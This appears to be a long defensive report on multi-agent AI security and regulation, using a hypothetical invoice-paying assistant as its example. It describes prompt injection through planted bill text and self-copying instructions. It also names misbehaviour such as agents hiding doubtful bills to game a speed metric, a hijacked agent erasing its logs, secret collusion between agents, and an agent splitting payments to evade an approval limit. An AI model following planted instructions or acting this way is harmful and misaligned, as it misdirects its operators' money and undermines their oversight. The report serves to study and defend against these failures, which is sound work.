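It is better to design a multi-agent system so that failures don't spread than to clean up after agents have misled one another, which is slow and may never be complete. Designers can draw on lists of threats, catalogues of controls, and architectures, which set out a system's parts and how they connect. Threat lists and controls are plentiful, but most of the controls were written for ordinary software, and NIST has not finished adapting them to groups of agents. Architectures are scarcer, particularly ones with working code and published tests.

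### Threat lists from OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies OWASP's general list of agent threats to real multi-agent systems. It is built around MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, and the designer looks for weaknesses in each layer and then for attacks that pass from one layer to another. The Alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* compares six older methods, such as STRIDE, and explains where they fall short on agents.

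| MAESTRO layer | A possible threat to the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Foundation models | The model follows an instruction in a bill |
| Data operations | A false note about a supplier's bank enters shared memory |
| Agent frameworks | The orchestrator drops a warning when it shortens a report |
| Deployment and infrastructure | A thief copies a bank key from a settings file |
| Evaluation and observability | An agent can edit its own log |
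| Security and compliance | The payments role permits transfers to any account |
| Agent ecosystem | A supplier's hijacked billing agent sends a false bill |

The invoice attack crosses most of these layers. The invoice arrives from the ecosystem and enters the company's data, the model follows its instructions, and the framework passes the result to the payments sub-agent. If the company had a different specialist review each layer, each might find their own layer acceptable.

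MAESTRO's *Quickstart*, part of a playbook derived from the OWASP guide, describes a 30-minute exercise for producing a first threat model. The designer spends five minutes each on the system's business purpose, its layers and its trust boundaries, ten on the main threats, and five on quick mitigations. For the invoice assistant, the trust boundaries deserve the most care. One obvious boundary is between the outside mail and the research sub-agent. Another is between the sub-agent's report and the orchestrator, because a report based on a stranger's mail is no more trustworthy than the mail. A team that drew only the first boundary would treat the false account number as internal information.

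In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) list failures that they think OWASP's taxonomy doesn't model well. These include unsafe escalation of delegated authority, hidden coordination between agents, and "metric overfitting", where agents optimize a score at the expense of the real goal. For example, an invoice assistant rewarded for clearing bills quickly might stop reporting doubtful ones.

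Threat modelling of this kind helps by making a team draw the whole system. But two companies could find the same threats this way and build very different systems, including one that still sends money to the attacker.

Broad design principles leave a similar gap. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google and Microsoft, has a working group on secure design patterns for agents. In 2025 it published principles calling for agents that stay within set bounds, answer to accountable people and can be checked by others. The company would still have to decide which of its agents may message which and what the messages may contain.

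### NIST's unfinished overlay

NIST's planned control overlays would adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. Companies that already use the catalogue would not have to learn a new system. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) describes extending NIST's existing documents as the most common position among respondents, and names Amazon, Microsoft and the telecoms association USTelecom among its supporters.

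NIST's overlay project began in 2025 as COSAiS, and NIST renamed it COSIS on 20 October 2026. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. On 2 December the page still did not have the text of the multi-agent overlay. For that use case, *COSAiS Use Cases* gives only a statement of purpose, which defines multi-agent systems as several agents working together towards complex goals with limited human supervision.

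The only overlay text available to download was a January outline for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In it, NIST (2026) planned five volumes, with the one on agents last. It intended to release drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. Neither draft had appeared on the project page by December, so the agent volume may well be late too.

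The outline does show what the company would eventually get. Each entry names a control, the stage of the system's life when it applies, any changes to its wording, and the attack it addresses. The sample entry for least privilege, AC-06, calls for giving users, services, models and pipelines only the access they need. A multi-agent version could add that a sub-agent must not inherit the orchestrator's access. The company can already use general controls listed in the outline, including system partitioning (SC-32), process isolation (SC-39) and limiting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats (SI-10(05)). NIST says the overlays are voluntary.

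NIST's method could leave a gap in the multi-agent volume because it builds the overlays by matching controls to the attacks in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. That taxonomy doesn't cover failures without an attacker, such as a duplicate payment made because a bank responded slowly and an orchestrator replanned. To cover cascading failures properly, NIST would also need to work from another source, such as a list of failures caused by accidents and poor design.

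### What Agent2Agent secures

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 so that agents from different developers could work together. Suppose a supplier's billing agent uses it to contact the invoice assistant. The billing agent reads the assistant's public description, opens an encrypted connection, proves its identity through ordinary web authentication and then sends a task. If the assistant needs more information, the billing agent supplies it under the same task ID, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* explains.

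Encryption stops outsiders from reading or changing the messages, and authentication stops a stranger from posing as the supplier. But if the task is to record a new bank account, authentication confirms only who sent the request. The billing agent may have followed a planted instruction, so the bank details could be false even though the request is authentic. Even an honest supplier shouldn't be able to redirect the company's money unless the company checks the change first.

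*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) points out that A2A has no way to set or enforce rules on which agents may contact each other, or to check those contacts as they happen. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) says that protocols such as A2A and MCP have no built-in security. This overstates the problem with A2A, which offers verifiable identities and encryption but leaves companies to supply their own rules for which agents to contact and how to handle their requests.

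### SAGA, an architecture with working code

SAGA supplies rules about whom to talk to. Syros and colleagues, at Northeastern University, presented it at NDSS, an academic security conference, in 2026. They designed it mainly for agents on people's own devices, but the company could use it to control how suppliers' agents reach its research sub-agent:

1. The finance clerk registers with a central service called the Provider. An outside identity service confirms that the clerk is a real person.
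2. The clerk registers the research sub-agent with its name, network address and public keys, and uploads a batch of signed one-time keys.
3. The clerk writes a contact policy, which lists the agents that may approach the sub-agent and how many one-time keys each may use.
4. The supplier's agent asks the Provider for access. If the policy allows it, the Provider sends the sub-agent's address and a single one-time key, and deducts that key from the supplier's allowance.
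5. The supplier's agent contacts the sub-agent directly. Both compute a shared secret, and the sub-agent uses it to encrypt an access token, which it sends back.
6. The supplier's agent attaches the token to every request. The sub-agent checks that the token belongs to that agent, has not expired and has requests left.

The fifth step uses the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Suppose the secret half of the sub-agent's one-time key is a, and the supplier agent's secret key is b. The matching public keys are gᵃ and gᵇ, where g is a fixed number and all results are remainders after division by a large prime. Each side combines its own secret with the other's public key:

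(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ

Both get the same number, and nobody who has only the public keys can feasibly compute it. SAGA's code uses an elliptic-curve version of this method. The token also contains the supplier agent's public key, so another agent that stole the token could not use it without the supplier's secret keys.

Contact rules can cover one agent or a whole organisation, and the most specific rule applies. The clerk could allow a supplier's billing agent 15 one-time keys and set the value for every other agent at that supplier to −1, which blocks them. If each token is good for 10 requests, the billing agent can make at most

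15 × 10 = 150 requests

before the clerk has to renew its allowance. The clerk can also block it earlier.

#### The cost of the checks

More requests per token mean fewer trips to the Provider, but a hijacked agent can then do more before anyone checks its access again. If an agent makes m requests and each token covers Q of them, the total delay is

(round trip to the Provider + 7 ms) × ⌈m ÷ Q⌉

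The 7 milliseconds are for cryptography, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds, 100 requests would be delayed by 15.7 seconds in total if each needed a new token, or by about 1.6 seconds if each token covered 10 requests.

The delay SAGA adds is small compared with the time language models take to run. In one test, in which two agents worked together on an expense report, the model took 26.9 seconds and the network 1.3 seconds. With the agents in Asia and Europe, the Provider in the western United States and 10 requests per token, SAGA added an estimated 0.165 seconds, or about 0.6 per cent. Registering a user or an agent took the Provider about 0.2 seconds, but each registers only once.

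#### What SAGA stops

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight kinds of misbehaving agent. It blocked seven, including agents that impersonated others, used expired or stolen tokens, contacted someone without permission or tried to register copies of themselves. The eighth had a valid token, so SAGA let it in until the token expired, as intended.

The invoice attack is like that eighth case, since the attacker needs only one request from a supplier the company already deals with. SAGA gives an attacker fewer chances but does not examine what an agent asks for. Syros and colleagues say that limits on contact also help contain instructions that spread between agents. That is plausible when the instructions spread slowly, but they did not test it with planted text. They recommend combining SAGA with defences against prompt injection.

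They also assume that attackers cannot steal users' login details or secret keys, that all agents have public internet addresses, that the network blocks floods of traffic, and that the Provider follows the rules. The last assumption is the most worrying, because one compromised Provider could affect every agent that relies on it.

#### When the Provider is compromised

Laws and colleagues, two of whom helped develop SAGA, carried out attacks from a compromised Provider. Such a Provider can register users without checking that they are real people, hand out extra one-time keys, or ignore an owner's request to shut down an agent. Running several copies of the Provider doesn't necessarily help. SAGA's developers suggested doing this with Raft, which keeps a service running when some copies crash but does not protect against copies that send false information.

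Laws and colleagues then built versions in which a large enough group of copies must agree on every operation. This gave the strongest protection but handled the most common requests at only about 1 per cent of ordinary SAGA's rate. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95 per cent of ordinary SAGA's capacity, and having agents send the Provider test questions kept about 85 per cent. A hybrid version reserves the strongest protection for the most privileged agents.

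Monitoring would suit many uses, but it usually detects misconduct only after it has started. It could not undo a Provider's leak of email addresses and passwords, or reverse a payment that had already gone through. The payments sub-agent would therefore be a good candidate for the expensive protection if it accepted requests from outside the company, but it is simpler not to let it accept any.

### A safer version of the invoice assistant

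The company could build its three-agent system in seven steps. The design is hypothetical, so it would need testing before anyone relied on it. The table lists each step with the failure it should limit and the closest guidance.

| Step | Failure it should limit | Closest guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reading from paying | The agent that reads a planted instruction can also move money | General SP 800-53 controls on partitioning and isolation |
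| Give messages fixed fields | Planted text copies itself into the next agent's prompt | OWASP's Top 10 for agents |
| Pass on only narrowed authority | A hijacked sub-agent uses the clerk's other permissions | NIST's identity tenets |
| Keep memory separate | A note saved from one bill redirects a later payment | OWASP on rolling back poisoned memory, which covers only the clean-up |
| Cap retries and spending | A slow bank leads to repeated payments | Li and colleagues on rate limits, though not on retries shared between agents |
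| Log outside the agents' reach | A hijacked agent removes the evidence | NIST's identity tenets |
| Test the whole system | Agents pass their own tests and fail together | No NIST test exists, though Mallah raised the problem |

The research sub-agent can read the invoice mailbox and purchase orders but cannot connect to the bank. The payments sub-agent can request transfers but never opens invoices. The orchestrator cannot read these documents or request transfers. Each runs as a separate process with its own keys. This split alone would not stop the original attack, in which the account number was passed along in an ordinary report.

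Fixed fields close that route. The research sub-agent's report contains a supplier chosen from the company's list of 50, an invoice number, a purchase-order number and an amount. It has no account number and no space for comments. Ordinary code takes the account from the company's own records. If the two reference numbers have six digits each and the amount can be anything up to $10,000 in whole cents, the report can carry about

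log₂(50 × 10⁶ × 10⁶ × 10⁶) ≈ 65 bits

That is enough for about eight characters of ordinary text, which is too short for an instruction that copies itself from agent to agent. But a report with no comments also can't include a useful warning. Ordinary code should therefore compare the account on the bill with the one on record and hold the payment for a person to review if they differ, so that the check doesn't depend on the orchestrator passing on a warning.

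The authority for Friday's run covers payments of up to $10,000 to approved suppliers and expires when the run ends. None of the three agents may change a supplier's bank details, because the company's records determine where the money goes.

The payments sub-agent starts every Friday with no memory. The research sub-agent may keep notes, such as how a supplier lays out its bills, but no other agent can read them, and anything copied from a bill is deleted after the run. The company keeps its record of completed payments separate from the agents' memory, so the assistant will still have an accurate list of what it has paid if the company has to restore an old copy of an agent's memory.

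Only the transfer tool may retry, and it makes at most three attempts per bill. Fifty bills therefore produce at most 150 requests to the bank, compared with 1,350 if all three layers could retry. Ordinary code builds the payment reference from the supplier and invoice number. A second attempt therefore has the same reference even if the orchestrator has written a new plan, and the bank can reject the duplicate. If the company normally pays about $100,000 on a Friday, it could set a combined limit of $120,000 for all the agents.

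A gateway outside the agents records every message and tool call before passing it on. Agents can add entries only by acting through the gateway, and they cannot edit old ones. Each entry includes a short code computed from the previous one, so anyone checking the log can tell if an entry is missing. NIST's general guidance on log management, SP 800-92, was not written with agents in mind. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change to support investigations of AI incidents, possibly by adding records of where data came from.

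For the final step, testers plant text in a bill and check where the money goes, which matters more than whether the research sub-agent was fooled. They should also delay the bank's response, lose a message and restore an old memory, because those failures can spread without an attacker. Testing four faults in each of three agents gives 12 single faults and 48 pairs of faults in different agents, which is manageable. With ten agents, the same plan gives 40 single faults and 720 pairs.

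### Why secure parts can make an insecure system

Testing each agent separately is not enough, because security does not always carry over from the parts to the whole. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems could each satisfy a standard definition of keeping secrets but violate it once connected. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar problem when one protected CaMeL agent instructed another.

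Problems often come from what each part assumes about the others. Suppose the company adds a records agent that updates suppliers' bank details. The payments sub-agent pays only accounts on record, which is safe as long as someone has checked every change to those records. The records agent enters exactly what it receives, so it relies on someone having checked the request first. Both agents work correctly and would pass their own tests, but nobody does the checking. A designer can look for such gaps by listing what each part assumes and identifying another part, or a person, that guarantees each assumption. In this example, the designer would find that nobody guarantees that changes to bank details are checked.

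Mathematical proofs can provide some guarantees for a whole system. Muruaga proves that his gateway never allows a sequence of actions that completes a prohibited combination. The proof requires that the list of prohibited combinations be complete and that the gateway check actions one at a time. If it checked two agents' actions simultaneously, one agent could read a contract while the other sent an email, because each action could pass its check before the gateway recorded the other.

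Completing the list is the harder condition. If the agents have 15 types of action between them, there are 105 possible pairs. Some harmful sequences need three steps, and there are

15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730

ordered sequences of three different actions. Someone has to decide which of these are dangerous, and most will depend on the details. Reading mail and then paying a supplier is theft in one case and the assistant's job in another. Muruaga's basic threat model also has only one compromised agent or tool at a time and an attacker who cannot carry anything over from one session to the next. An instruction that copies itself into several agents' memories violates both conditions.

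Theory is even less helpful when agents communicate in ordinary language. Schroeder de Witt argued in a 2025 paper on open problems in multi-agent security that free-form communication lets agents take on new tasks but also makes secret collusion and coordinated attacks possible. The invoice assistant can avoid much of this problem by using fixed fields because its work is so regular. But a team of research or programming agents would be much less useful if its members could exchange only supplier codes and amounts.

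### The case for one agent

A company might reasonably ask why it needs several agents. A single agent has one history to investigate and no other agents to deceive. Li and colleagues note that a weak agent working through a stronger one can avoid access controls that would apply if one agent did the whole job. The number of pairs that might exchange messages also grows quickly, from 3 with three agents to 45 with ten.

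More agents can also mean more requests for approval. Nguyen and colleagues describe a five-agent workflow that produces five approval cards for what looks like one operation. They warn that attackers could time a dangerous request for a busy period, when people approve without looking.

Splitting the work still has advantages. It lets the company keep the bank key away from the agent that reads strangers' mail, which is the separation the company most wants. An agent with too many tools can also choose the wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues cite tests in which overloaded agents did so up to half the time, though they add that the rate varies with the model and the tools.

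But a system can separate reading from paying without using two agents. In CaMeL, the model that reads untrusted text has no tools, and ordinary code makes the tool calls. The invoice assistant could be even simpler, because its payments sub-agent receives four fields, looks up an account and calls the bank, which doesn't require a language model. The orchestrator follows the same steps every Friday, so ordinary code could replace it too, leaving one model that reads bills and fills in a form.

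That would probably be the safest design for this job and the easiest to test. Several agents make more sense when a task needs more tools than one model can handle well, or when the steps are too varied to write down in advance. Sometimes the company has no choice, because a supplier's billing agent will be separate and under someone else's control however the company designs its own system.

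## How guidance becomes a requirement

A company can ignore nearly all the designs and tests described so far, because the guidance recommending them is voluntary. But even without a new law, a large customer can write the guidance into a contract, an insurer can make it a condition of cover, and a court can treat following it as what a careful company would have done.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework appeared in executive orders, state AI laws and federal procurement requirements within 18 months of its release in January 2023, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The article predicts that whatever NIST publishes on agents in 2026 will reach vendor questionnaires and lawsuits by 2027. That date looks early, since NIST has not yet released a draft of its control overlay for agents.

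### Five routes

| Route | How it binds a company | What has begun for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | A government or large company buys only from suppliers that meet its conditions | Some buyers ask for support for MCP |
| Certification | Customers expect a certificate from an outside assessor | A start-up certifies agents under its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Contracts and insurance | A customer or insurer makes controls a condition of the deal | The first policy tied to AIUC-1 took effect in February 2026 |
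| Harmonised standards | Following the standard is the easiest way to show compliance with a law | A European draft appeared in May 2026 |
| Reasonable care | A court compares the company's conduct with what a careful company would do | Lawyers expect such cases |

Federal agencies already ask contractors to show that they follow the AI RMF, but that framework lets the company decide what permissions an agent has and how to test it. Private buyers ask for MCP mainly to avoid depending on one vendor. Since authorization is optional in MCP, an agent can support MCP and still have few limits on what it does.

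A contract can be more exact. The National Law Review article advises customers to settle who is liable when an agent takes an unauthorised action, whether the agent may gain extra privileges, who may read its logs and how quickly the vendor must be able to cut off its access. The last term would affect the design, because a vendor that promised to cut off the invoice assistant's access within five minutes could not rely on hour-long tokens that the bank gateway never checks with the issuer.

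Published guidance can be evidence of reasonable care, but following common practice is not always a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for lost barges because its tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tug operators supplied radios. A company whose payments agent had no check outside the model might face a similar argument, because such checks are cheap and well known.

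Lawsuits over agents have started on other grounds. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's agent had not properly identified itself on Amazon's systems. Perplexity therefore had a direct interest in rules on agent identity when it wrote to NIST in March 2026.

### What AIUC-1 requires

Certification has gone furthest in turning guidance into requirements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the certification standard AIUC-1 in 2025. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, the company's founders are Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of the research organisation METR. The 15 July 2026 release of the standard has 51 active requirements in six families. It accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors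 the world's financial system.

| Family | Active requirements | An example for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's data access to what its task needs |
| B. Security | 10 | Prevent actions outside the agent's authorised scope |
| C. Safety | 12 | Test important changes before putting them into use |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls, such as unauthorised transfers |
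| E. Accountability | 15 | Keep logs that help explain a bad payment |
| F. Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyber attacks |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a developer should have and others that are optional. For tool calls, the developer should restrict the agent to approved functions, validate inputs before execution, cap transactions and log every call. An auditor can check all this by reading code and settings. But a developer could meet the "validate inputs" control by checking only that an account number has the right number of digits, which would let the invoice attack through.

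Most controls on delegation and multi-agent design are optional. Developers can choose whether to give each agent its own identity, issue permissions for one subtask at a time, or prevent a sub-agent from silently inheriting an orchestrator's privileges. Signed messages between agents, tamper-evident logs and records of what each sub-agent was asked to do are also optional. A certificate therefore does not guarantee that a payments sub-agent has less authority than its orchestrator.

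Joshi and colleagues point out that AIUC-1 sets objectives, such as preventing unauthorised actions, without specifying how software should enforce them at runtime. This leaves room for better designs but also means two certified agents may have very different protection.

### Fixed or adaptive tests

Under requirement B001, developers should arrange adversarial testing at least every three months, including red-teaming, prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls. Every quarter, outside assessors also test the agent's tool calls and check for harmful, irrelevant and made-up outputs. By comparison, HITRUST, a US body that certifies information security, requires AI security assessments before a new model goes into use and at least once a year.

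B001 does not require an adaptive attacker, set a number of queries or define a pass mark. Some red teams may revise their attacks as they go, but a buyer can't infer that from the requirement. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes more than 5,000 simulations modelled on documented failures, which suggests a large set of prepared cases. TecnoAndroid reports that AI systems run and analyse the tests, and people make the final check.

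Suppose an agent passed all 5,000 cases and they were divided evenly among the six families. About 833 would concern security. By the rule for tests without a failure, the true failure rate on independent cases of that kind could still be about

3 ÷ 833 ≈ 0.36%

That would be a good result, but it would apply only to attacks like the documented ones.

A standard can also become outdated. The July text gives NIST's 2023 taxonomy of attacks as an example of how to classify risks, although NIST had issued a new edition in 2025. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, one of its auditors, but an auditor who followed the example would be using a list that is older than most of today's agents.

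### Who tests, who audits and who gets paid

Schellman (2026), an audit and compliance firm, announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and BSI, the British standards body, advertises the service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. According to Schellman, AIUC first helps the developer fix any gaps and then tests the agent. The auditor then examines the evidence, including production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC issues the certificate.

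Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, questions the arrangement behind AIUC-1 certification in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. The developer chooses the auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. Zeltser compares this to the way credit-rating agencies took money from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

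AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. The strength of that incentive depends on who pays the claims. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company with a policy tied to AIUC-1. According to AIUC's announcement, unnamed "leading insurers" offered the cover. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC mainly risks its reputation.

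AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB and said that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured an agent properly. It also warned that reliance on a few assessors or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If hundreds of companies bought agents that had passed the same 5,000 test cases, an attack unlike any of those cases might work on many of the agents at once.

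Customers may soon see AIUC-1 more often. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies list the certification in its public registry, and *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC has partnered with the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the joint offering as a combination of AIUC-1 and SOC 2, the AICPA's established report on a service provider's controls. Many business customers already ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report, so they could begin to request the combination routinely.

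### The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Paying invoices is not listed as a high-risk use, so the requirement would probably not apply to the invoice assistant. It would apply to an agent that shortlists job applicants, which an applicant could try to manipulate by planting an instruction in a CV.

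The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Companies do not have to follow these standards. But once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that any company following it meets the legal duties the standard covers. A company that does not follow the standard has to show in some other way that it meets those duties, so most will probably follow it.

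CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), prEN 18282, is the draft standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change. A notice from DIN, the German standards institute, also titled *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 May as the publication date and 15 July as the end of the public enquiry.

To speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote when the enquiry result is positive. The committee then holds comments for the next version, which it begins as soon as the first is published. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary. If prEN 18282 is published without that vote, a comment that it neglects agents would not change the first edition.

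### How well the European draft fits agents

Parts of the draft fit agents well. The attacks it defines include indirect prompt injection. Its definition of data poisoning includes data the system retrieves while running, which seems to cover a false entry in an agent's memory. It also has clauses on the attacker's knowledge and on acceptance criteria, both of which an adaptive test needs.

The draft's structure suits older kinds of AI better. Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws each get separate guidance on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. All threats to generative AI share one clause of about a page, and no heading mentions agents, tools or delegation. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes a very different result, such as an image with added noise. A false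 bill doesn't need this kind of change, because it can be an ordinary document with the wrong account number.

The draft also covers only attacks by malicious third parties, so it would not apply to an agent that splits a payment on its own initiative to avoid an approval limit. It excludes conventional cybersecurity too, and companies may put tokens, permissions and isolated processes in that category, even though these controls would limit the damage if the recruitment agent followed a planted instruction. A provider might therefore improve the model and its filters under the AI standard without anyone checking whether the agent needed to be able to email every applicant.

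The draft lets a provider use alternative measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies them in its technical documentation. This could allow new designs, such as ones that track where data came from, but it could also allow a weak substitute with a well-written justification.

### Voluntary federal guidance and an Illinois audit law

U.S. federal guidance on agent security is voluntary, including the work under NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative. Bank regulators could have set firmer expectations but so far have not. Joshi and colleagues report that in April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance on model risk, although they said banks remain responsible for governing such systems. A bank with an invoice assistant must therefore control it, but the guidance gives no specific criteria for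 doing so.

Illinois has passed a binding rule that requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The company with the invoice assistant is not one of these developers, so the audit would cover only its model supplier. AIUC argues that assessing the model alone cannot show whether a particular agent is properly controlled, because that also depends on the agent's tools, permissions and approval points.

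### An auditor needs a pass mark

Some controls are easy to audit. For example, an auditor can check whether ordinary code compares the account number with the company's records before every transfer. It is much harder to judge how well a system resists attack.

A contract might require an attack success rate below 5 per cent. If it specifies a fixed set of attacks, the vendor can train its model on them and will probably keep passing, even after real attackers switch to new ones. If it requires an adaptive attacker, the result depends on which one the auditor uses, as it did in DeepMind's tests. Two honest auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same agent unless the contract also specified the attacker's version, knowledge and budget.

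Frequent tests only partly solve this. Quarterly testing keeps results at most three months old instead of a year, but rerunning last quarter's attacks mainly checks for regressions.

Auditors also lack a criterion for delegation. They can confirm that an orchestrator stays within its permissions, but if the standard has no rule on how much authority may pass to a sub-agent, they have no clear basis for failing an orchestrator that passes on all of its authority.

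When a system has several agents, the auditor must also decide which parts to assess. A certificate for the payments sub-agent alone could be accurate even if that sub-agent receives false account numbers from the research sub-agent. AIUC recommends that financial institutions include sub-agents, delegated authority and connected systems in an assessment. Someone would then have to test these together, but there is no agreed method for doing so.

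### Whether to set standards now or later

AIUC-1 partly supports Anthropic's warning that prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs too early. One of its requirements is real-time input filtering, and adaptive attackers have beaten most of the filters researchers tested. Not every requirement applies to every product, but if customers came to expect this one, a developer whose code already kept untrusted account numbers away from the transfer tool might still have to add a filter, and its false alarms could leave legitimate bills unpaid.

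Early standards can also favour incumbents, because the cost of an audit does not grow in proportion to revenue. A $50,000 audit would take 5 per cent of annual revenue at a start-up that earns $1 million, but 0.005 per cent at a vendor that earns $1 billion. The start-up might have the safer design and still lose a sale because it can't afford the certificate. Large vendors also find it easier to send staff to the committees that write the rules.

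The best argument for acting now is that companies already use agents, so waiting lets vendors define good security. The National Law Review article cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 14.4 per cent of organisations reported that their agents went live with full security approval. The figure needs some caution because Gravitee sells tools for managing agents. Even so, buyers rarely have access to the strongest attackers and cannot easily check a vendor's claims.

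Mallah's proposals for mandatory disclosure and independent assessment would help with this. AIUC, which sells independent assessments, also favours them. The *National Law Review* article advises companies to treat NIST's work as a compliance requirement before it becomes one.

Those who want to wait before making guidance mandatory have the stronger case on attack scores, because a fixed pass mark would soon be misleading. Their case is weaker on basic controls such as least privilege, which engineers have understood since 1975. Future benchmarks are unlikely to show that an agent that reads email from strangers should also hold bank credentials.

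A versioned profile could treat the two differently. It would list the requirements for one kind of agent, such as agents that make payments, and give each piece of evidence an expiry date. The periods in this example are illustrative.

| Evidence for a payments agent | When it expires |
|---|---|
| Ordinary code checks every payee against the company's records | After two years, or when the tools or permissions change |
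| Each agent has its own identity and only the authority its task needs | After one year, or when the company adds an agent |
| The agent passes a test by a named version of an adaptive attacker | After three months, or when the model changes |

AIUC's advice to the FSB already includes much of this. AIUC suggests that assurance records include the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, any open findings and the changes that should trigger a new assessment, such as a new model, tool, memory or transaction limit, or new threats. CEN and CENELEC's plan to start a second edition immediately follows the same idea but is slower, and a new edition does not by itself end certificates issued under the old one.

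Expiry dates would make certification more expensive. If the provider released a new model every six weeks, the adaptive test would have to run almost nine times a year instead of four. AIUC recommends retesting only what a change affects, but a new model can change how the agent responds to everything it reads. Small vendors would find the extra tests hardest to afford, so shared public tests would help them more than another private certificate.

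An expired test result must also have consequences. The company could write into its contract that the invoice assistant's limit falls from $10,000 to $500 per payment until the vendor produces a new result. The assistant could still pay most small bills on Friday, and the vendor would have a good reason to run the test again.
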